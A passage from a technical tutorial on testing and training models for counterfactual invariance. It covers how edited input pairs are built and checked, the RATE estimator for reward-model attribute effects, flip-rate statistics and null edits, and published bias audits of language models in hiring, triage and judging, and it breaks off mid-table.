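Reweighting by the inputs does not change how the label depends on them, so it cannot imitate an environment where the relation between colour and label reverses. It protects instead against shifts that make some predicted values more common. Yang and colleagues also combine their penalty with a method that uses real environments, and on gene-perturbation data the combination had the lowest worst-case error in most settings.

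### What several sources reveal about one attribute

Suppose a developer has résumés and hiring decisions from ten companies and wants a model that ignores applicants' names. If the association between names and hiring differs across companies, IRM has some basis for removing the name, although ten companies may be too few to rule out combinations of the name with other features. If every company favours men's names to the same degree, IRM has no basis for removing the name, and data from more such companies would not help.

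The developer can also check a finished model by comparing how often applicants with the same score were hired at each company. A difference shows that the score means different things at different companies, but it does not show that the model uses the name. Companies with different hiring standards would produce such a difference even if the model never saw a name. If the rates are equal, the model could still use the name in the same way at every company.

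Sometimes the source itself is the nuisance attribute, as when a diagnostic model should ignore which hospital took a scan. Full IRM then requires that patients with the same score have the disease equally often in every hospital. If 10% of patients have the disease in one hospital and 30% in another, an IRM score that estimates the probability of disease must average 10% in the first and 30% in the second, so it violates marginal matching. The score also doesn't have to be counterfactually invariant, because the condition compares different patients with the same score, not two scans of one patient.

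Choosing sources means judging what should stay constant, and Lopez-Paz notes that there is no general recipe for making that judgement. For a particular attribute, the correlation check of Zhou and colleagues at least shows whether its correlation with the label varies across the available sources. If the correlation is strong and nearly the same in every source, a model trained with IRM is likely to use the attribute.

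## Building pairs that differ in one attribute

Changing the attribute Z in one input and scoring both versions is a more direct test than comparing data sources. The test is reliable only if the edit changes Z and whatever Z would really have affected, and nothing else.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of two problems with rewrites by the language model GPT-4o. One original response said that it didn't understand the question and asked what "task rabbit" meant. GPT-4o was told to make the response positive and change nothing else, but it replaced the response with an explanation of Task Rabbit, which changed the content as well as the tone. In another case, a reviewer said they had been kind to give "the worst movie" a 2 instead of a 1. GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" but kept the 2, which doesn't fit a positive review.

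### Ways to make the second version

The easiest way to build such pairs is to fill in a template. "The situation makes ___ feel angry" becomes a pair when the blank holds "my son" in one version and "my daughter" in the other, with nothing else changed. A handful of templates yields thousands of pairs, but the result can depend on the template's wording. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded templates from earlier bias tests while keeping their meaning. For a sentiment classifier, 13 of 40 rewordings changed the conclusion about whether it favoured men, women or neither. In 12 of those 13, the gender difference only gained or lost statistical significance, which can happen by chance. But in a test of whether one sentence follows from another, switching the template from active to passive turned a gender gap of 11 percentage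 points into one of 18 points in the opposite direction.

Swapping words or names in real documents keeps the variety of natural text, and it works well when a few words carry the whole attribute. The typical problem is that other clues to the attribute remain. A résumé whose name has been changed from Emily to Daniel may still mention captaining a women's football team. The new word may also not fit its context. Veitch and colleagues replaced positive adjectives with random negative ones, which could change "comfortable shoe" to "rude shoe".

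People can avoid such nonsense by writing the pairs themselves. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) describes how crowdworkers made the pairs in CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews. Each worker rewrote a review to change the value of one concept, such as the ambiance, and tried to keep everything else constant. This is slow and expensive, and people tend to change as few words as possible, even where a diner who had experienced the different ambiance would have written a quite different review.

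A language model can do the same job at scale. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice for about $60. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a prompt that lists the concepts in a question and marks which to change and which to keep. The model edits the question and then judges whether the result is still coherent. The typical defect is that the model also cleans up text it wasn't told to change. For example, GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction.

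In a simulator, the true counterfactual is known because the builder decides what causes what. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) builds one that produces job applicants' personal statements. Equations with random noise set each applicant's gender, education, experience and other attributes. GPT-4o then writes the statement from these attributes, an invented persona and an outline based on a real statement. To produce the counterfactual, the researchers keep the noise, persona and outline, change one attribute, recompute everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the statement again with its randomness switched off. However, these counterfactuals are true only of the simulated applicants. The statements can also fail to convey the attributes they were written from, and human annotators could find only 84.7% of the intended attribute values in them.

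*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) generates true counterfactuals for a language model's own text. A language model uses random numbers to choose each word, and reusing the same numbers after altering the model gives the text it would have written instead. In the paper's experiments, common ways of altering one fact or trait inside a model often changed the meaning of other parts of the text too.

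Simulators are most useful for evaluating the other methods. Toker and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro edit texts from three simulated settings, then used the edits to estimate how much each attribute affected a model's predictions. The edits ranked pairs of effects correctly 49% of the time, which is about chance. Looking up similar existing texts that already had the desired attribute value raised this to 74%. The comparison favors lookup, because the existing texts followed the simulator's rules while Gemini had to infer them. Still, earlier work on CEBaB had found that language-model edits beat lookup. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to people and language models both making minimal edits. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that either has produced the right counterfactual.

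### Deciding what should stay fixed

Whether an edit has changed too little depends on what one thinks Z causes and which of those effects should count. In the simulated job applications, gender affects an applicant's quality grade only through attributes such as education and work experience, so swapping the name while holding those attributes fixed leaves the correct grade unchanged. If the attributes are allowed to change with gender, the grade probabilities shift by a total of 0.37 on average.

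As with the gendered wording of résumés, the right edit depends on whether Z is the name or gender itself. If Z is gender, the editor should also change education, but real data are rarely enough to determine by how much.

Letting a language model decide how much to change may not help. Toker and colleagues compared prompts on the job applications. One told Gemini to keep the causes of the edited attribute fixed but let its consequences change, which is the correct instruction for this simulator. They describe it as the best prompt, but in their results a prompt that fixed every other attribute did slightly better, putting effects in the right order 58% of the time instead of 54%. A model can introduce more error by guessing the consequences wrongly than by leaving them unchanged.

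Length raises the same problem. Suppose the original answer is "Take the 9:05 train." A longer version, "I would suggest that you take the train that leaves at 9:05," adds only words. Another, "Take the 9:05 train from platform 2, which arrives at 10:10," adds information that the traveller may want. A developer who worries about padding needs the first kind of pair, because a reward model should score the more informative answer higher. If Z is the level of detail, the second kind is right, and Z is probably no longer a nuisance. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make an answer longer and "change *nothing* else", which leaves unclear whether new facts count as a change.

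### Changing a patient's sex in an X-ray

Even a perfect tool for editing medical images would not remove the need for this judgement. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, consider a "male counterfactual" of a woman's chest X-ray. Sex influences torso shape, tissue distribution, organ size and how some diseases appear. Changing all of these produces a typical male image, but changing only some requires deciding which differences belong to sex and which, such as body mass index, are only correlated with it. Breast tissue can also obscure what lies behind it, so it may be appropriate for a diagnostic model's prediction to be less certain for the original image than for the edited one.

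In principle, one could require invariance along some causal paths and not others. In 2023, Petersen and colleagues knew of no work that did this for medical images. The approach would need a correct causal graph and usually measurements of every variable in it.

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, ask the narrower question of what an X-ray would look like if the patient's sex were different but their age, the camera view and the presence of an effusion (fluid around the lungs) were the same. They checked the generated images with separate classifiers. After a sex edit, the classifiers detected the new sex in 96.4% of images, but the original effusion status in only 80.7%. Classifier error may explain part of that loss, but probably not all of it, because the same classifier detected the original status in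 88.7% of images from another generator. However, that generator changed the sex successfully in only 81.8% of images.

*An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (Min, You and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse problem, in which disease edits also alter demographic features. Its model prevents this by confining each edit to one region of the image. This approach suits a local disease better than it suits sex or age, which, as Xing and colleagues point out, affect the whole image.

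Editing disease in an image also requires causal judgement. Patients with a severe effusion are less mobile, so staff more often X-ray them lying down. An edit that adds an effusion could therefore keep the original view or change it, and Xing and colleagues built their system to allow either.

### Cancelling the rewriter's errors by rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues developed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) to measure how an attribute affects a reward model's scores when the rewrites are imperfect. They tested it on film reviews in which they had added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. The attribute was whether a review began with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. One review got these scores:

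| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

The rewrite scores two points higher than the original because GPT-4o fixed the typos, so comparing them wrongly suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero, because neither has typos.

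To see why this works in general, fix the prompt and write the reward as g(z, t) + h(v). Here z is the value of the attribute, t stands for features that the rewriter never changes, such as the topic, and v for features that it may change by accident, such as spelling. For an original with Z = 1, subtracting the rewrite's reward from the original's gives

[g(1, t) − g(0, t)] + [h(v) − h(v′)],

where v′ describes the accidental features after rewriting. The first bracket is the effect of Z. The second is the effect of the tidying, and averaging over more answers does not remove it. For originals with Z = 0, the second bracket has the opposite sign. The errors can therefore cancel in the overall average if the two groups are equally large and equally untidy, but not if untidiness goes along with Z, as it did here.

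RATE rewrites the rewrite to restore Z = 1, which gives new accidental features v″, and then compares the two rewrites:

[g(1, t) − g(0, t)] + [h(v″) − h(v′)].

If v′ and v″ come from the same distribution, the second bracket averages zero. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is then unbiased, with a typical error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n answers. They make two main assumptions:

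1. The accidental features have the same distribution after rewriting, whichever way the rewriter is changing Z.
2. The reward is a sum of the form above, so fixing a typo is worth the same for every value of Z and every topic.

Length could violate the first assumption. If GPT-4o adds facts when it lengthens an answer and removes them when it shortens one, the two rewrites differ in facts as well as words, and RATE's estimate of the effect of length includes the effect of those facts. The second assumption fails if a typo lowers the score more in a long answer than in a short one.

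RATE estimates an average effect. In any single pair, v′ and v″ can still differ, so the difference between the two scores is a noisy measure of Z's effect on that answer's score. Opposite effects on different answers can also cancel in the average, so an estimate of zero does not establish invariance.

In the vowel experiment, RATE stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the single-rewrite and naive estimates became increasingly negative. The naive estimate compares the average scores of different reviews with and without the attribute. In a second test, the researchers measured how much a review's length affects a sentiment classifier's score, an effect that should also be close to zero. As they made long reviews more likely to be positive, RATE again stayed near zero, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly, and the naive estimate changed greatly.

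They then applied RATE to several leading reward models. The naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was meant to correct several biases in another model, FsfairX, including its preference for length. By RATE's estimate, the improvement on length was smaller than it had seemed, and the correction may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

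The scores of eight randomly sampled answers, which the paper prints in full, show how much the second rewrite can change the measured effect of length. The longer version scored higher in all eight comparisons between an original and its rewrite, by 0.019 on average. It scored higher in only five of the eight comparisons between two rewrites, and the average difference was 0.002. Eight answers are too few for a firm estimate, and nobody knows the true effects for these reward models. But if GPT-4o added useful facts along with words, the effect of padding alone may be even smaller than RATE's estimate.

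### How well language models make counterfactual edits

Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, in *CoBe* (2026), tested models' editing directly with 2,377 short scenarios. Models must rewrite each one as if one event had been different. A correct answer changes everything that follows from that event, leaves everything else alone, and adjusts connecting words such as "because" and "despite". GPT-5.4 Pro succeeded in 55.7% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 52.4%. Among the smaller open models, Gemma-27B reached 48.5% and Llama3-8B 33.6%.

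A common error in all the models was to edit something that the change would not have affected. In one scenario, steel fractured because its high carbon content had made it brittle. When asked what would have happened if the steel had not fractured, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the cause to fit the new outcome by lowering the carbon content. The correct edit keeps the steel brittle and says that it held anyway. A similar mistake could spoil a pair of résumés. A model asked to make an applicant a woman might also make her a nurse, because the two often go together in its training data.

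Other edits changed too little. In one scenario, a woman walks east across the Brooklyn Bridge at 8 AM, facing the morning sun. When the time changed to 6 PM, Llama3-8B had her facing the setting sun while still walking east.

The scores probably understate what the models can do, because the grader, Claude Opus 4.7, was stricter than people. In a sample of 100 answers from one model, the majority of three human raters accepted 67, while the agreement figures imply that the grader accepted 48. Raghavan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to points of grammar and specialist knowledge that the raters missed. The raters were unanimous on only 65 answers, which suggests that the right edit is often debatable. These tasks are also harder than swapping a name, because the model has to work out the consequences of the change. Newer models may do better, but developers should measure the error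 rate on their own kind of edit instead of relying on either figure.

### Checks before using a set of pairs

The first check is whether Z changed at all. Counting words is enough for length, but sentiment and sex require human labels or a classifier other than the model under test. Xing and colleagues tried two ways of adapting RadEdit, an X-ray editor that normally takes text prompts. Their classifier assigned the intended sex to 55% of the edited images with one method and 16% with the other. A diagnostic model could look invariant to sex on such pairs because many of them do not differ in sex.

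Next, the edit must leave the rest of the meaning unchanged. A developer can label the other important attributes before and after the edit, as Xing and colleagues did for effusion, and confirm that the correct answer is still correct. Asking a language model whether the text is coherent, as in *Walk the Talk?*, should catch contradictions such as a rave review with a score of 2. Inputs to which Z does not apply should be left out. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, the final question was about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size".

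Automatic checks miss some faults, so people should also read a random sample of pairs. Toker and colleagues had annotators rate how likely it was that the same person had written both texts, the second in a parallel world where one attribute was different. The average was 4.4 out of 5 overall and 4.1 for the job applications. It helps to use several raters, since the CoBe raters often disagreed. It also helps to include unedited inputs, to show which flaws were there before the edit. For *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), six radiologists rated 100 synthetic mammograms for realism and for whether the edited tissue looked healthy. Some of the apparent flaws may have come from the source images, which had problems such as low contrast and cropped tissue. Even if reviewers find no faulty pair in a sample of 100, the true share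 of faulty pairs could still be as high as 3%.

Even good pairs differ in small ways that have nothing to do with Z. A null edit measures how much these differences matter by putting an input through the same process without changing Z. For a name swap, the null edit substitutes another name of the same gender and race, as Young and Matthews did in their triage study. For a language-model rewrite, it can be a paraphrase that keeps the length and tone. For an image generator, it requests the attributes that the image already has. Xing and colleagues used null edits to show that a generator trained on one collection of X-rays distorted the area around the lungs in images from another, even when no change was requested. Retraining the part that encodes and decodes images cut the measured difference between the originals and their null edits from 0.092 to 0.015.

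A null edit should change about as much of the input as the real edit does, because replacing one name shows little about the side effects of rewriting a whole page. RATE's second rewrite can serve as the null edit, since it has the same value of Z as the original but has been through the rewriter twice. In the eight sampled answers, rewriting twice moved the score up or down by 0.019 on average, compared with 0.007 between the longer and shorter rewrites. Rewriting therefore affected these scores more than length did.

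## Measuring the difference on pairs

With a checked set of pairs and access to the model, an auditor can measure invariance directly. The audit has five steps:

1. Decide how large a change would matter, before scoring anything.
2. Score both members of every pair, in separate requests.
3. Report the distance between the two score distributions next to the differences within pairs.
4. Measure null edits in the same way.
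5. Break the results down by type of input.

The tolerance in step 1 depends on how people will use the score. For a résumé scorer, it could be the share of decisions that may change. For a reward model, it could be a fraction of the typical gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) had language models assess the same patients under eight combinations of race and sex. They treated an average difference as negligible if it was reliably within one point on a 0–10 pain scale, which is half the change that matters clinically to patients with chronic pain. They considered this margin generous for a question about bias, so they also tested margins of 0.5 and 0.25 points.

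Separate requests matter because a model that sees both versions at once can tell they are nearly identical. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five models to rank four applications side by side, with ties allowed. The models declared a tie every time the applications differed only in the applicants' names, and also every time they differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. We therefore can't tell from the ties how names affect a model that reads one application at a time.

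If one version of an input produces no valid score, the auditor should drop its partner too. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks, applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than applicants with White names. The scores for the two groups came from different applications, and the difference shrank to 0.01 when the researchers corrected for this.

### Four ways to summarise the differences

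The difference for each pair is the edited version's score minus the original's. Four statistics summarise these differences, and each can miss something.

| Statistic | Definition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of pairs whose decision changes | Direction, and changes that do not cross the threshold |
| Mean signed difference | Average difference, keeping plus and minus signs | Changes in opposite directions, which cancel |
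| Mean absolute difference | Average size of the difference, ignoring its sign | Direction, and whether a few inputs account for most of the change |
| 95th percentile of the absolute difference | The size that 95% of differences do not exceed | How large the other 5% are |

Two scorers are tested on 1,000 pairs. One changes every score by 1 point, while the other changes 20 scores by 50 points and leaves the rest alone. The mean absolute difference is 1 point for both. The 95th percentile is 1 for the first scorer and 0 for the second, which makes the second look better. Only a higher percentile, such as the 99th, shows the 20 large changes.

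The RATE method of Reber and colleagues estimates a mean signed difference. Random noise averages out of that statistic as the number of pairs grows, but not out of the other three.

A flip rate should also be reported with the pass rate. In their triage study, Young and Matthews found that telling Gemini-3-Flash to reason step by step barely changed its flip rate, from 11.7% to 11.6%. But the model now put 93% of cases in the most urgent level, so at most about 14% of pairs could differ. It therefore changed its answer in most of the pairs where it chose any other level.

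### A worked example

Suppose an auditor changes the names on 1,000 résumés and gets these results:

| | Passes with the new name | Fails with the new name |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes with the original name** | 220 | 80 |
| **Fails with the original name** | 80 | 620 |

The pass rate is 30% in both versions, so the distance between the two distributions of decisions is zero, and so is the mean signed difference. The usual significance test for paired yes-or-no results is McNemar's test. If b pairs pass only in the original version and c pass only in the edited one, the test statistic is

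(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

Here McNemar's statistic is 1/160, or about 0.006, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The test shows no significant difference because it also compares pass rates. The originals have 220 + b passes and the edited versions have 220 + c, so the two rates are equal exactly when b = c. Pairing makes the comparison more precise, but the test still can't detect changes that cancel out.

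The flip rate is 160/1,000, or 16%. Its standard error is √(0.16 × 0.84/1,000), or about 1.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of 13.7% to 18.3%. An auditor who had set a tolerance of 5% would reject the scorer, unless null edits explained most of the flips.

Even the average effect is uncertain. The mean signed difference has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the new names could still raise or lower the pass rate by up to 2.5 points. To show that an average effect is negligible, the auditor needs a confidence interval that lies entirely within the tolerance, not just a non-significant test.

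### Why subtracting the null rate is not exact

Now suppose that null edits change 5% of decisions on the same résumés. Some of the 16% then has nothing to do with the attribute, but subtracting 5% does not establish that the attribute accounts for the remaining 11%.

Each résumé now has three versions: the original, the null edit and the real edit. If both edits make the same incidental changes, the attribute's own effect is the difference between the results of the two edits. The share of decisions that differ between them could be from 11% to 21%. It is 11% if the 160 résumés that flipped under the real edit include all 50 that flipped under the null edit, because those 50 get the same result in both edited versions, and 21% if they include none of them. The auditor can find the actual share by comparing the two edited versions of each résumé.

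The null rate can also exceed the rate for the real edit. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 11 language models on short descriptions of decisions in ten fields, such as hiring and lending. Changing names or other demographic details flipped 2.2% of decisions on average, while changing only punctuation or a single synonym flipped about 5%. This result gives no evidence that the models respond to demographics in particular, but it does not rule out a small effect.

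Whether an edit is null depends on the attribute. Swapping one man's name for another's is a null edit if the attribute is gender, but not if the attribute is the name itself.

### Models that answer differently each time

Many language models choose words partly at random, so a decision can change even when the input doesn't. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran identical emergency cases repeatedly through six models. The share of runs that disagreed, which they call the instability floor, ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across models. Within one model, it was lowest for moving a patient to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for advising caution with controlled drugs (17.9%). An auditor therefore has to measure the floor for the particular model and decision.

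Suppose a résumé passes with probability p under the original name and q under the new one. If the auditor runs each version once, independently, the two results differ with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)².

The terms in square brackets are the rates at which two runs of the same version disagree. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that the effect of the name, q − p, appears only as a square. If the new name raises the pass probability from 70% to 80%, two runs of the original disagree 42% of the time, two runs of the new version disagree 32% of the time, and one run of each disagrees 38% of the time. The ten-point effect adds only one point to the average floor of 37%. An auditor who reran only the originals would get a floor of 42%, which is higher than the 38% flip rate.

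Young and Matthews's triage data show how much this matters. They measured a rerun rate only for Gemini-3-Flash, but one of their prompts gives a rough floor for all five models. That prompt removed the patient's name, age and gender and made the pronouns neutral, so the two members of each pair should be identical.

| Model | Gap between women and men in the two most urgent levels | Flip rate, full text | Flip rate, details removed | Women rated less urgent, per man rated less urgent |
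|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.1 points | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.4 points | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.4 points | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.2 points | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.7 points | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Most of Mistral's 12.7% flip rate may reflect ordinary instability rather than sensitivity to gender that cancelled out between patients, because the model changed its answer just as often when details such as the patient's age were removed. This baseline for instability is only approximate, since removing age can make a case harder to judge.

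For DeepSeek, subtraction would leave an effect of 0.1 points. But the woman's version received the lower urgency in about 8.2% of pairs and the man's in 3.8%. Random disagreement would not produce this imbalance, which disappeared when the details were removed.

A signed test such as McNemar's can therefore detect a consistent effect that does not show up in the flip rate, and it needs only one run of each version. Effects in opposite directions are harder to detect because the auditor has to run both versions repeatedly. The auditor can then estimate the mean of (q − p)², regardless of the effects' directions, by subtracting the average floor of the two versions from the flip rate between them. Estimating the effect on one particular résumé takes many more runs. If its pass probability is near 50%, ten runs of each version give a standard error of about 22 percentage points, and 100 runs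 of each give about 7.

Shared random seeds can reduce the noise. In the simplest case, the model draws a number between 0 and 1 and passes the résumé if the number is below the pass probability. If both versions use the same number, the results differ only when it falls between 0.7 and 0.8, which happens 10% of the time, compared with 38% for separate draws. Seeds help less with long answers, because the texts can become increasingly different after the first different word. Some services also ignore seeds. In the pain study, Young and Matthews compared flip rates with the same seed and with different seeds, since a working seed should make the same-seed rate lower.

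Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model pick the most likely word every time, does not always remove the randomness. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that it eliminated disagreement in three of the four models they ran on their own computer, but a model on a commercial service still disagreed with itself in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking a majority vote over five runs reduced their main model's floor by 39%, but the audit then measures the voting system rather than a single answer.

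Instability is often concentrated in a few inputs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a language model chose the better of two answers to each of 80 prompts, ten times per prompt. It gave the same verdict all ten times for 92.5% of the prompts. For the others, two runs disagreed about 38% of the time. Rerunning a case under its original name is therefore an easy way to find decisions a person should review.

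### How many pairs, and of what kind

If there are no flips in 1,000 independent pairs, the true flip rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no flips would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, no flips in n pairs is consistent with a rate of up to about 3/n. A service that handles a million résumés a year could pass such a test with a flip rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 changed decisions a year. When Basu and Chakraborty had Kimi-K2.5 extract the facts and let a fixed rule decide, they saw no flips in 473 pairs. Their 95% interval, calculated slightly differently, ran up to 0.8%.

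These calculations assume independent pairs. Putting 100 names on one résumé mostly tests that résumé, so the auditor should calculate uncertainty from the number of résumés. The pain study collected at least 720 responses per model configuration on six cases the researchers wrote. If names had no effect, each case would be equally likely to show a difference in either direction, giving 2⁶ = 64 patterns. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/64, or 0.031, which is too large to be significant after correction for the study's seven comparisons between patients. The researchers relied mainly on 50 more cases written by a clinical expert.

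Breaking results down by type of input can reveal patterns that are not visible in an overall figure, but it needs enough cases of each type. In the triage study, DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs with chest pain and the man less urgent in 10, a far larger imbalance than for all complaints together. With Gemini-3-Flash, patients under 45 had the most flips, but those flips did not disadvantage women. Among patients aged 65 or over, the woman received the lower urgency about twice as often as the man.

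Basu and Chakraborty found an even larger difference between fields. Changing the source of a claim, for example from a leading bank's analyst to an investor's blog, flipped 5.8% of decisions overall but 22.6% of investment recommendations. With about 110 pairs in that category, the interval ran from 15.7% to 31.5%. An auditor who checks many categories should correct for the number of tests, because one in twenty would otherwise look significant by chance.

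### What published audits report

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 language models whether to call back fictitious applicants for real entry-level jobs. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except that one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. The researchers report average gaps, McNemar tests and the number of decisions that changed in each direction. The flip rates below are calculated from those counts. A positive gap means the model favoured White names.

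| Model | Callback rate | Average gap | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 points | 5.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 points | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 points (not significant) | 7.4% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 points (not significant) | 11.7% |

The two models with no significant gap changed more decisions than the two with a significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini called back 871 applicants only under the White name and 904 only under the Black name. GPT-oss-120b's 11.7% flip rate is larger than it seems because the model called back so few people. It rejected under one name roughly 45% of the applicants it accepted under the other. Gao and colleagues interpret the newer models' small gaps as a move towards neutrality, which is true of the averages. Because their design has no null edits, it cannot show how many of the flips come from race, from the particular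 names or from instability in the model.

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had one language model summarise résumés under eight names and another rate each applicant's fit for a job from 1 to 10. When GPT-4o-mini rated the résumés directly, some groups scored consistently higher than others, and 5.6% of pairs of names fell on opposite sides of a pass mark of 6. When it saw only the summary's final sentence, which assessed the applicant's fit, the group differences were no longer detectable. An audit of group averages would have shown an improvement, but the share of pairs split by the pass mark rose to 8.8%. With Gemma as the judge, that share rose from 2.9% to 10.2%.

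Variation between reruns again explains part of this. Nghiem and colleagues looked for unusually large changes in the tone of that final sentence when the name changed. In between 72% and 88% of the cases they found, the tone also changed unusually much when they kept the name and changed only the random seed, so changing the name mostly affected cases that were already unstable.

Audits of language models that judge other models' answers also show that averages don't reveal how often individual verdicts change. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts. Rerunning the same comparison moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of prompts. Telling the judge to prioritise accuracy raised the share of changed outcomes 6.7 percentage points above the rerun rate but barely moved the overall score. *Does the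 Judge Prefer English?* (2026) translated the material to be judged. On one set of questions, four judges averaged 92.7% accuracy in English, but 12.9% of their verdicts changed when the material was translated into Chinese.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) changed the length of answers and reported average shifts. Three judges preferred the expanded answers by 0.24 to 0.44, a Claude model preferred the shorter ones by 0.12, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. The test also compared complete answers with truncated versions, which were worse, and every judge preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of cases. Edits like these, which should change the score, are a useful control, as in the CausalRM tests with altered final answers.

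The flip rate also depends on which answer is edited. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) counts flipped verdicts in twelve bias tests. Verdicts that were originally right flipped more often than wrong ones, largely because of the design. Most of the edits made the worse answer more appealing or the better one less appealing, and neither change can overturn a verdict that already favors the worse answer.

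### What a passed audit covers

A passed audit covers only the edits and inputs the auditor tested. A precise claim might read: "On 3,000 résumés for engineering jobs, swapping men's and women's first names from this list changed no decisions, so the flip rate is probably below 0.1%." It would also include the model version, prompt and settings. The claim would not cover a résumé that reveals gender through a women's football team, or one for a nursing job.

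The claim should state the settings used, because they can change the result. In the pain study, the share of responses that gave the same White male patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models and settings. In the triage study, asking DeepSeek to reason step by step raised its flip rate from 12.0% to 57.5%, though some of that increase may be due to instability. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that an audit "certifies the interface and wording it tests".

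They also checked how small an effect their audit could detect by planting known disparities in the models' rankings. The audit estimated a planted gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48. It estimated a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval included zero, so the audit could have missed a real effect of that size. Auditors of individual changes can run the same check by altering the decisions in a known share of pairs and seeing whether the analysis recovers that share.

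A language model's answers change as it trains on a reward model, so the auditor should sample new answers during training, make pairs from them and repeat the measurements.

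## Training on pairs instead of distributions

A developer who can make good pairs for an audit can also make some for training. Write x for an input, x′ for its edited version, y for the label they share, g for the model's score and ℓ for the ordinary training loss. There are three ways to use the pair:

- **Augmentation** adds the edited example to the training data, so the loss becomes ℓ(x, y) + ℓ(x′, y).
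- **Pairing** penalises the difference between the two scores: ℓ(x, y) + λ|g(x) − g(x′)|.
- **A constraint** minimises ℓ(x, y) over only those models for which g(x) = g(x′) on every training pair.

Pairing and constraints act directly on the quantity that an MMD penalty leaves out, the difference between one input's two scores.

### One pair in a model with two features

Suppose a model scores an answer as ax + bz, where x is the answer's quality and z is its length. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. In a clean pair, the two answers have the same x but their z differs by a nonzero amount d, so their scores differ by bd. Requiring equal scores on even one such pair forces b = 0.

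Marginal matching requires the covariance between score and length, ρa + b, to be zero, which gives b = −ρa. If ρ = 0.5 and a = 1, the matched model deducts half a point for each additional standard deviation of length. Matching removes the weight on length only if quality and length are uncorrelated.

Training on pairs also works when changing Z should change other features. In the insurance example, the two versions of a driver (X = 5 with A = 1, and X = 4 with A = 0) differ by 1 in both features, so a premium aX + bA is the same for both only if a + b = 0. The invariant premium is therefore a(X − A).

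Augmentation needs many more edits. Let z be 1 or −1 equally often and unrelated to x, and let b₀ be the weight that least squares gives it. If a randomly chosen share q of the examples get a copy with z reversed and the same label, the weight becomes

b₀(1 − q)/(1 + q).

Copying 10% of the examples leaves 82% of the weight, and only copying all of them removes it. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) describes the general aim, which is to use copies under every value of the attribute to imitate data in which the attribute is unrelated to the label. Its examples include clinical notes rewritten in other styles.

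With pairing and a loss of half the squared error, the weight shrinks by 2λ until it reaches zero, then stays there. In a linear model, every clean pair gives the same information about b, so one pair is again enough. A neural network can respond to Z differently for each input, so the number and variety of pairs matter in practice.

### Counterfactual logit pairing

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) introduced the pairing penalty for classifiers that detect toxic comments. The paper's ordinary classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. The paper calls the method counterfactual logit pairing because it compares logits, the scores before conversion to probabilities.

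They trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments, swapping identity terms such as "gay" and "Jewish", and held some terms out of training. The table shows the average absolute difference in predicted probability when they swapped terms in short, non-toxic comments from another forum.

| Training | Gap, 35 training terms | Gap, held-out terms |
|---|---|---|
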